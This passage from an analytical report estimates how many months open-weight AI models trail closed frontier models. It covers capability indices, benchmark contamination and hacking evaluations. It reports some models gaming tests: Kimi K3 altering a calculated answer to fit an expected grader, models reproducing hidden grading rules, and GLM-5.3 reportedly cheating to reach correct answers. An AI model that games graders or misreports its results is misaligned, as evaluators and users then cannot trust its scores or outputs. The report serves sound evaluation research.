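| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 |
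| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | none by mid-August 2026 | | over 5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | none by mid-August 2026 | | over 3 |

The lag appears to narrow if the series starts with GPT-4, but to widen if it starts with GPT-4o. Since the end of 2024, it has stayed between seven and nine months. The individual figures are also sensitive to small errors in the scores. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, beats GPT-4o by less than 0.2 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The data therefore don't support a steady narrowing or widening, but they do support the more limited claim that no later closed model has kept its lead over open-weight models for as long as GPT-4 did. The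 discussion *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found a similar start to the series on WeirdML, where it also took more than a year for an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, to match GPT-4.

The trend differs between scales. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb's tracker shows the lag falling from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. On the ECI, the lag rises between the same two models. OpenAI's o1-mini passed DeepSeek-V3's score three and a half months before DeepSeek-V3 came out, and Gemini 3 Pro passed GLM-5.2's score almost seven months before GLM-5.2 came out.

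The mix of subjects may explain some of this disagreement. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a post on Doubleword's company blog, calculates the lag separately on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag stays almost flat at just under five months, but the lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures rose moderately. An index that weights coding heavily will therefore tend to show open-weight models catching up, even if they are slipping further behind in most other subjects.

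### Kimi K3 and uneven releases

Epoch AI has not updated its general estimate of the lag since Kimi K3 was released. Its index of work on open-weight models, which runs to late October 2026, lists the May study as its latest on the general ECI. An October study covers Z.ai's GLM-5.3 but measures only hacking, where the lag was six to seven months. The September scores include Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.3.

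Those scores let us extend the calculation to mid-August. On 15 July, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model, 10.5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 was released the next day with a score of 157.3, which cut the gap to 5.2 points. Measured by central scores, the lag fell from 7.9 months to 4.4. In *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Axios wrote at the launch that China appeared to be "rapidly erasing America's lead in advanced AI".

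The average gap changed much less. Between 29 May and 13 August it was about 8.6 points, because the wide gap before Kimi K3 offset the narrow one after it. The average for January to May was about 9 points based on the September scores, compared with the 8 that Epoch AI reported before revising the scores. On this evidence, Kimi K3 brought the average back to roughly where it had been. The September data don't cover releases after mid-August, so they can't show whether Kimi K3 began a period of smaller gaps.

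The newsletter Interconnects judged after the launch that the gap had shrunk from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five, and that open models were the closest to the frontier since DeepSeek-R1. The estimate of three to five months fits the ECI figure of 4.4 months on the day of release. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 doesn't quite fit, because Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking was only 2.7 points behind the frontier when it came out in July 2025, although GPT-5 widened the gap again less than two weeks later.

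Because models are released at intervals, a follower's score usually falls between those of two successive record holders, and the lag can be measured from the release of either one. Kimi K2.5 appeared nine months after o3, the record holder just below it, but less than six months after GPT-5, the first model to score above it. The wait table counts from the release of the lower-scoring record holder, while Epoch AI's stricter rule counts from that of the higher-scoring one. This is one reason the waits in the table are longer than Epoch AI's six months.

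scaling01's range of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3 is a bracket between these two dates. The author calculated it from a preliminary score of 155.5. Epoch AI's later figure is almost two points higher, but it still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the bracket hasn't changed.

A third option is to fit a trend line to each group and measure the distance between the lines. scaling01 did this on the ECI and found a lag of 6.1 months, and prefers the method because it treats both groups alike and doesn't depend on who released a model last. But a trend line responds slowly to a real change of pace. If Kimi K3 marks such a change, 6.1 months is too long, but if it is an outlier, the bracket understates the usual lag.

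### Levels that no open-weight model has reached

An average over completed matches leaves out the closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet. In a young data set, this biases the average towards short lags, because those end first. Epoch AI's October 2025 average had this bias, since it covered only levels that both open-weight and closed models had reached. The best open-weight model with a score at the time was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at 139.6. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 on the same version of the scale and had been out for six and a half months, but the average left out the levels near its score. On the September 2026 scores, an open-weight model matched o3 nine months after its release.

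Missing test results pushed the October estimate in the other direction. Epoch AI warned that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because it didn't have enough results to score several strong open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Later scores support the warning. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had already come out in July 2025, now scores almost three points higher than the DeepSeek-R1 version that Epoch AI had treated as the best open-weight model.

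A daily average accounts better for unfinished waits. Until a follower reaches the next level, the lag grows by one day each day, and all of that time enters the average. When the US-China series ended in December 2025, its average included the eight months in which no Chinese model had surpassed o3. The last value in such a series is still only the length of the wait so far. By mid-August 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had gone more than five months without an open-weight match, so its final lag must be longer than five months.

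### Announcement, training and release dates

Most lag studies use release dates because they are public. For some models, the choice of date matters as much as the choice of matching rule. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5, the first open-weight model to pass o3's score, came 9.4 months after the release but 13.2 months after the presentation. The release date is better for measuring when people could use the capability, although the released version may have differed from the one OpenAI presented. For an open-weight model, the equivalent date is when people can first download the parameters, which can be later than the announcement.

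Training end dates would be a better guide than release dates to which developers are technically ahead. Developers rarely publish them, but the effect of a delay between training and release is easy to calculate. Suppose an open-weight model comes out five months after the closed model it matches. If the closed model was released three months after its training ended and the open-weight model one month after, the two finished training 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 months apart. If both developers waited equally long, the release lag and the training lag are the same.

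scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add about a month to the true gap. For one model, part of the delay is public. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. But scaling01 cautions that the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic later described, and that comparable dates for other models are unknown.

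### Stronger models that developers hold back

Epoch AI thinks its estimate may understate the true gap, because its scores leave out the models that closed developers hold back.

Mythos Preview gives an idea of the size of this effect. Anthropic did not make it generally available, and Epoch AI's frontier doesn't include it. scaling01 derives an ECI of about 161 for it, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166, from Anthropic's own version of the index. If the frontier had included a model with that score from 24 February onward, the average score gap for January to May would have been one to two points larger, or roughly a month to a month and a half of progress.

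The backward-looking lag would not have changed, because a hidden model affects it only once a follower reaches the same level, and no open-weight model was near 161. The first public model above 161 was GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April. When an open-weight model reaches that level, its lag will be two months longer if counted from the day Anthropic's employees first had Mythos Preview than if counted from GPT-5.5 Pro's release.

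Unreleased models probably make the measured gap too small, since closed developers have commercial and safety reasons to keep their strongest models private for longer. Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, so the bias could in principle go the other way. Epoch AI suspects that a second bias also makes the gap look too small, because open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

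## Checking whether the match survives unseen questions

A model can match an earlier frontier model on public benchmarks and still do worse than it on questions that the later model's developer has never seen. The measured lag is then too short. This happens when familiarity with a test raises the later model's score more than the earlier one's, so a check has to cover both models. If familiarity adds five points to both scores, the date of the match doesn't change.

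### Four ways a score can exceed ability

A model's test score can be inflated if the test's own questions and answers leak into the training data. A developer can also tune a model towards a known test without using its questions, for example by training the model on the answer format or guessing what the grading program rewards. Training data may also include look-alike tasks, which have different wording but the same solution, often unintentionally. And a company can publish results only for the benchmarks on which its model does well, though those results may all be accurate.

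| Cause of the high score | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Leaked questions | The model writes out test questions or hidden grading rules that were not in its input |
| Tuning towards a known test | The score falls after small changes to the tasks |
| Look-alike tasks | The score holds on new questions in the same style, but not on other tests of the same skill |
| Selective reporting | Outsiders can reproduce the published scores, but the model does worse on benchmarks they chose beforehand |

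Epoch AI reran GPQA on frontier models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most scores closely matched those the developers had reported. Outright exaggeration therefore seems rare, but rerunning a published test can't detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised the answers will score just as well again.

The launch of Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. Moonshot AI published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of them. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work with tools, while none tested hacking, biology, chemistry or very long inputs, and none was a serious mathematics test. On FrontierMath, which Moonshot had left out, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

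### Writing a fresh copy of a test

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models scored above 95% on it, and many people suspected that the questions had leaked into training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). They matched the new problems to the originals in number of solution steps and size of answers. When they mixed one new problem with four old ones, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder.

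Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the frontier models of the time did about equally well on both sets. The original scores therefore make the lag look too short, since the inflation was largely limited to the followers.

Leaks probably caused part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops, but the relationship was only moderate. The drops don't mean that the models had merely memorised answers. Microsoft's small Phi-2 lost 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2 had therefore caught up with Llama 2-70B, though not with every model it had matched on GSM8K.

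A steady score also doesn't prove that a model never saw the test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the frontier models may have trained on some GSM8K questions too, but were good enough at arithmetic by then that it made no difference. Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score didn't drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone.

A fresh copy can also miss the effect of look-alike tasks in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the public training data for the model Olmo 3. They found look-alikes for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers usually filter their data by searching for wording shared with a benchmark,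 but none of the filters in the study removed more than 6.5% of the look-alikes.

Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, in half and trained Olmo 3 on look-alikes of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, including the one with no look-alikes in the training data. Accuracy on that half still rose by 10 to 11 points when they reduced the share of look-alikes to 4 in 10,000 training items, their estimate of how often they occur naturally. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, did not change, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 started near chance there. Gains on benchmarks other than MuSR were smaller.

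If look-alikes raise scores this way, a model could pass a check like GSM1k with no drop, since the new problems closely resemble the old ones. A researcher would need to test the same skill in a different way to detect the inflation.

### Leaks in recent open-weight models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of leaks. The researchers tested four open-weight base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test. Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer.

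The table shows the share of questions that leaked on two of their 20 benchmarks. It also shows the average score on all 20 before and after they marked every leaked question wrong. HumanEval is a set of programming exercises.

| Base model | Developer | HumanEval leaked | GPQA-Main leaked | Average score | With leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
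| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 34.6% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash falls from first place to last. It reproduced a spelling mistake from one of the HumanEval problems. The GPQA result matters most for measuring lag, because many lag studies use GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA-Main.

The adjusted scores are too low to serve as estimates of ability, because they count every leaked question as wrong, and a model might have solved some of those anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE-5.5-Flash drops from 91% to 17%. But 80% of the questions had leaked, and the model got about 86% of the others right. By that measure, the leak added about 5 points rather than 74. The 5-point estimate may be too low, because the method doesn't detect every leak, and even a model with a detected leak rate of 0% may have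 seen the questions.

Qin and colleagues also repeated two earlier studies of finished models. Terminal-Bench gives a model tasks to carry out on a computer and grades the results with a hidden program. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list its instructions, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro included the four vocal ranges that the grading program checks, although the task doesn't mention them. According to an automatic judge, it stated hidden rules during normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

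The other study, by Qin and colleagues, looked for signs that models had been tuned to the benchmark. It used 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and a second version of each with different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the modified ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, and Qin and colleagues ran no closed models on the modified tasks, so the drops don't show how far off the measured lag is.

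LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* compares open-weight and closed models. On the company's less familiar biology tests, Kimi K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, then five months old, though its coding scores were close to those of the newest closed models. Kimi K3 mentioned a grader, a reference solution or how the test was made in 61% of its attempts, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10–14% for the GPT-5.6 models. In one case, it calculated a value of 17.49 but reported 17.45 to match the answer it expected the grader to accept.

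LatchBio found these references with a keyword search and acknowledges that other models may think about graders without writing it down. Mentioning the grading doesn't seem to have raised Kimi K3's biology scores, since attempts that did so tended to score lower. The references may reflect how Moonshot trained the model, but they don't measure how inflated its other scores are.

### The lag on 17 public and private benchmarks

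If followers benefit more than leaders from familiar questions, their lag should be longer on held-out benchmarks, whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong, tests this with eight held-out and nine public benchmarks.

For each benchmark, the team set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time from when a closed model first crossed it to when an open-weight model first did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds that DeepSeek-R1 crossed about 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. When the same two models crossed several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counted the pair only once.

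Many benchmarks lacked results for some important models. The team therefore rejected a threshold if an untested model would probably have crossed it first and changed the lag significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial decisions, and the team sometimes overruled it, but only to keep data points it had rejected. About 110 data points remained. The team plotted each lag at the release date of the open-weight model, so recent figures are comparable with older ones even though open-weight models have not yet crossed the highest thresholds.

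This method produced the lags mentioned earlier, of 8 to 10 months on held-out benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. On both, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew. The waits on the ECI rose similarly, from four months for o1-mini, which DeepSeek-R1 matched, to between seven and nine months for later models.

The two sets of benchmarks don't overlap, so their agreement makes the trend more credible. The reason the lag is longer on held-out tests is less clear. The public set includes GSM8K and MMLU, which are old and nearly saturated, while the held-out set includes FrontierMath, WeirdML and the ARC-AGI puzzles. All three benchmarks in the study's reasoning category are held-out. Differences in difficulty and subject could therefore explain part of the longer lag. The source of the scores could also contribute, since developers reported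 about 70% of the GSM8K results themselves.

An earlier analysis of WeirdML alone, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, also found a long wait, with open-weight models still not matching o1's advance after 11 months. On the ECI, the first match to o1 took seven months.

At least one held-out test shows a short lag. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Kimi K3 on AA-Briefcase, a private set of office tasks that involve thousands of files. Kimi K3 came second with 1,543 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 1,574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,501. Fable 5 had come out only 37 days before Kimi K3, so the lag on this test was little more than a month. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals, but calls it naive to attribute their success to overfitting.

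### Two months or eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. On the benchmarks in its technical report, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it on different benchmarks and found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It considers two of them held-out and uncontaminated: its own PortBench and the semi-private version of the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles. The table shows these two and four of the seven others, with scores as percentages.

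| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | private | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 | no score |
| CTF Archive Diamond | public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | public | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| GPQA Diamond | public | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | public | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |

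DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. It is one point behind on GPQA Diamond and five points ahead on the mathematics test. Its PortBench score is close to that of GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini is a low-cost OpenAI model, but it cost more to run than DeepSeek V4 Pro on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

Critics objected that outsiders can't rerun PortBench, so they can't check whether CAISI overlooked a fault that affected only some of the models. They also noted that an American government agency was reporting American models ahead on a test that only it could run. They have some reason to be suspicious, because when CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

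DeepSeek V4 Pro is just as far behind on ARC-AGI-2 as it is on PortBench, so the result doesn't depend on PortBench alone. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is independent of CAISI, created ARC-AGI-2. But CAISI ran the test itself and averages the scores differently from the foundation, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the official ones.

The choice of subjects is a more serious problem than secrecy. CAISI gives each of five fields equal weight in its overall score. The full calculation used 16 benchmarks, but if it had used only the nine in the results table, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF Archive Diamond would each count for 20% and PortBench for 10%. The three tests with the widest gaps would carry half the weight. Committing to a set of benchmarks in advance prevents cherry-picking after the results are in, but someone still has to choose the subjects.

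CAISI's table also doesn't show that contamination caused the six-month disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on CTF Archive Diamond, almost as far behind as on the two held-out tests, even though CTF Archive Diamond's hacking challenges come from a public platform. CAISI ran only some of those challenges, though, so it estimated part of that score.

An earlier CAISI evaluation, from late 2025, supports the same conclusion. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was within about three points of GPT-5 on GPQA but scored only 40% on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 74%. Open-weight models seem to be further behind on work that takes many steps, whether or not the questions are public. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks could therefore explain much of the difference between two months and eight, even if its training data contained no test questions.

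### Errors that make the lag look too long

Anyone can host an open-weight model, and some do it badly. They may store the parameters with fewer digits to save memory, cut answers short or introduce software bugs. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that when Epoch AI tested several open models through different hosting companies, the same model's scores varied significantly. One comparison covered 15 hosts of Z.ai's GLM-4.6. The programmer Simon Willison notes that knowing the numerical precision a host uses isn't enough to predict how well the model will perform.

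Poor hosting can affect held-out benchmarks more than public ones. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and use an outside host that promises not to store data. If that host runs the model badly, the model will appear to do worse on unseen questions. The team that runs WeirdML and did the 17-benchmark study mentions this as a possible reason for the longer lag on held-out tests.

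CAISI avoided outside hosts by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented hardware with the developer's recommended settings. It then checked for errors by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA score. This is reassuring for question-and-answer tests, but less so for PortBench, where the model has to use tools over many steps. Hosting can also limit what testers can run. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

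Scores also depend on the software that gives a model its tools. On SWE-Bench Verified, changing this software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to The Decoder. A tester who has adapted the software to closed models may underrate an open-weight model.

Developers of closed models have also had access to some test questions that the public has not. To test a closed model, testers must send the questions to the developer's servers, whereas they can run an open-weight model on their own machines. ARC-AGI's semi-private questions have passed through such servers, and OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems. If this access raised closed models' scores, those models crossed thresholds earlier than they would have without it, and the measured lag on those tests is too long. Nobody has shown how large the effect is.

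Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives the closed group more chances of a lucky score. Suppose ten closed models and two open-weight models all have the same ability, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of two percentage points. On average, the best closed score will be about 3.1 points above the models' true level, and the best open-weight score about 1.1 points above it. The closed group will appear to lead by about two points because of chance alone.

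### Correcting a lag for inflated scores

Suppose that familiar questions have raised a follower's ECI score by 4 points, while the leaders' scores are accurate. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, the inflation hides

4 / 14 × 12 ≈ 3.4 months.

Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026 would rise from four months to 7.4, and the lag under its stricter rule would rise from six months to 9.4. If the leaders' scores were also 1 point too high, only the remaining 3 points would count, and the correction would fall from 3.4 months to 2.6.

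The 4-point correction is a plausible assumption. In the 17-benchmark study, the lag was about four months longer on held-out tests than on public ones, which corresponds to 4.7 points at the same pace. Contamination probably doesn't explain all of that difference, because the two sets of tests also differ in difficulty and subject. The correction also only partly applies to a score like the ECI, which already includes some held-out tests.

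The formula for a benchmark's expected score can convert a drop on modified tasks into ECI points. The change in capability equals the change in ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score, divided by the benchmark's slope. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fall from 75.8% to 62.5% corresponds to 3 points if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI and 8 points if it is as shallow as WeirdML. These estimates assume that the modified tasks are no harder than the originals. They also apply to only one benchmark. If the model's scores on the other benchmarks are sound, its overall ECI score will be off by much less.

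For a particular model, it is better to look up the corrected score in the record of past releases than to use the average pace. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI and had a lag of 4.4 months at launch, counted from GPT-5.4 Pro. If its true score were 153.3, the first closed model above it in the earlier table of waits would be GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the lag would be about seven months. This correction adds a little under three months, rather than the 3.4 months implied by the average pace, because the frontier moves in jumps. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi, who thinks the model does better on benchmarks than in practice, put the lag at no less than four months and most likely six, without doing any such calculation.

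## Checking whether the match holds on long tasks and in particular fields

A model that answers short questions as well as an earlier frontier model may still do worse on tasks with many steps, because small differences in reliability compound when each step depends on the one before. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%. Chance could easily hide the difference on a test of 100 single steps, but on a 32-step task with no retries, the first model finishes 0.99³² ≈ 72% of the time and the second 0.97³² ≈ 38%.

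In real tasks, models can often retry a failed step. Some steps are much harder than others, so a model may get stuck on one it can't do, however good it is at the rest. Long tasks are also expensive to build and run, so testers have few of them and the results are noisier.

### AISI's short and long hacking tests

In its July 2026 study, AISI tested the same models on short and long hacking tasks. The short test had 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight need at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 had about the same average success rate as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

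GLM-5.2 kept up at all four levels, but the top level has only eight tasks, so each one changes the score by 12.5 percentage points. The matches stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and let the models work 20 times as long on each.

The long test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 was behind the best closed models at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on this test must be more than seven months.

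In AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months, 4 months is GLM-5.2's lag on the short tasks and 7 months is its lag on the network, so the range is not a margin of error.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, though its other networks gave broadly similar results. The step count also doesn't show why a model stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked a particular hacking skill, which a single hard question on that skill would also have revealed. Or it may have been unable to sustain a long plan, which short tasks can't reveal.

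AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so its estimates of both lags may be slightly too long. It also gave every model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. At list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. More runs would help if DeepSeek V4 Pro fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck in the same place.

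AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The drop to 4 to 7 months suggests that open-weight models have moved closer to the frontier in hacking, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models. The waits on the ECI did not shorten in this way.

### Kimi K3 on the same network

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed one run in ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed six and seven in ten.

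Ten runs are too few to estimate Kimi K3's success rate precisely. With one success, the 95% confidence interval extends from under 1% to about 45%. The average step reached is more informative because it also counts how far the failed runs got, but it can't be converted into a lag in months, since the steps aren't equally hard.

Comparing Kimi K3 with models of known age gives a rough range for its lag. It got further on the network than GLM-5.2, which had equalled Opus 4.5, so its lag there was less than eight months. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, while GPT-5.5, by then almost three months old, had scored 41% in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was therefore at least about three months behind on that test. This comparison is approximate because the two publications give slightly different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 (21% and 24%).

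The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a trend line of hacking ability, but its position is much less certain than the other models'. It is based only on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all involve flaws in the same piece of browser software. The other models' positions are based on more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

The small number of tasks widens the error bar. Testing only one kind of hacking adds error that the bar doesn't include, since a model can be unusually good or bad at that kind. On CAISI's point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are about 20 points apart on ExploitBench but about 160 apart on CTF Archive, so CAISI would have rated them almost equal if it had used only ExploitBench.

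Kimi K3 scored far below the leading American models, though it may have been no further behind in time than usual. The American models averaged 76% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. As with GLM-5.2, the closed models' rapid progress that spring would explain the large gap in scores. The institutes also switched off the American developers' outer safeguards, so the results reflect the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do.

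The Decoder suggests that distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) could explain why Kimi K3 does better on general tests than at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This is speculation, and it doesn't extend to open-weight models in general, since GLM-5.2's lag on CAISI's scales is shorter in hacking than overall.

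### A shorter lag on newer networks

By the end of 2026, an open-weight model had done much better on long hacking tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about four months later, and released its parameters in November, about five months after Mythos 5.

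That is close to GLM-5.2's lag on short tasks. The networks were new, so leaked test material probably doesn't explain the result, though other researchers had found signs of it in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, so they may still differ in ways the test was too hard to show. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while open-weight models have become more capable.

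The security company Irregular found a longer delay using a looser standard. It tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, on 13 attack scenarios with many dependent steps, and the model completed three of them at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 came out eight months later, in August 2026. The standard is looser because models can show a similar progression without scoring equally, and counting scenarios completed "at least once" favours any model that gets more attempts.

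Memorised material can affect this kind of test too. In a separate exercise, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so this doesn't show that the estimated lag is too short.

### Six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index

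In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, using a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both score 171.

This lag looks longer than AISI's four months for GLM-5.2's short tasks mostly because of the dates used to count it. Lee and Barry (2026) published the estimate in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* in October, six to seven months after March and April. The lag is about four to five months if counted to GLM-5.3's launch in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the parameters for two weeks of safety testing, so the lag is that much longer for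 anyone who wanted to download the model.

Both ways of counting are valid. The August figure measures how long Z.ai took to reach the level, while the October figure measures how far behind users of the best open-weight model were on that day. Comparing one study's October figure with another's release-date figure would make open-weight models appear to have fallen further behind when nothing had changed.

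The cyber index that Epoch AI built to study Mythos Preview doesn't isolate long tasks. It combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well models construct exploits. Mantell and Stewart add that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

### METR's task lengths

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, directly measures the length of tasks that models can handle. It pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. The method resembles IRT, but it uses human working time as the measure of difficulty, so adding another model doesn't change the tasks' difficulty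 ratings.

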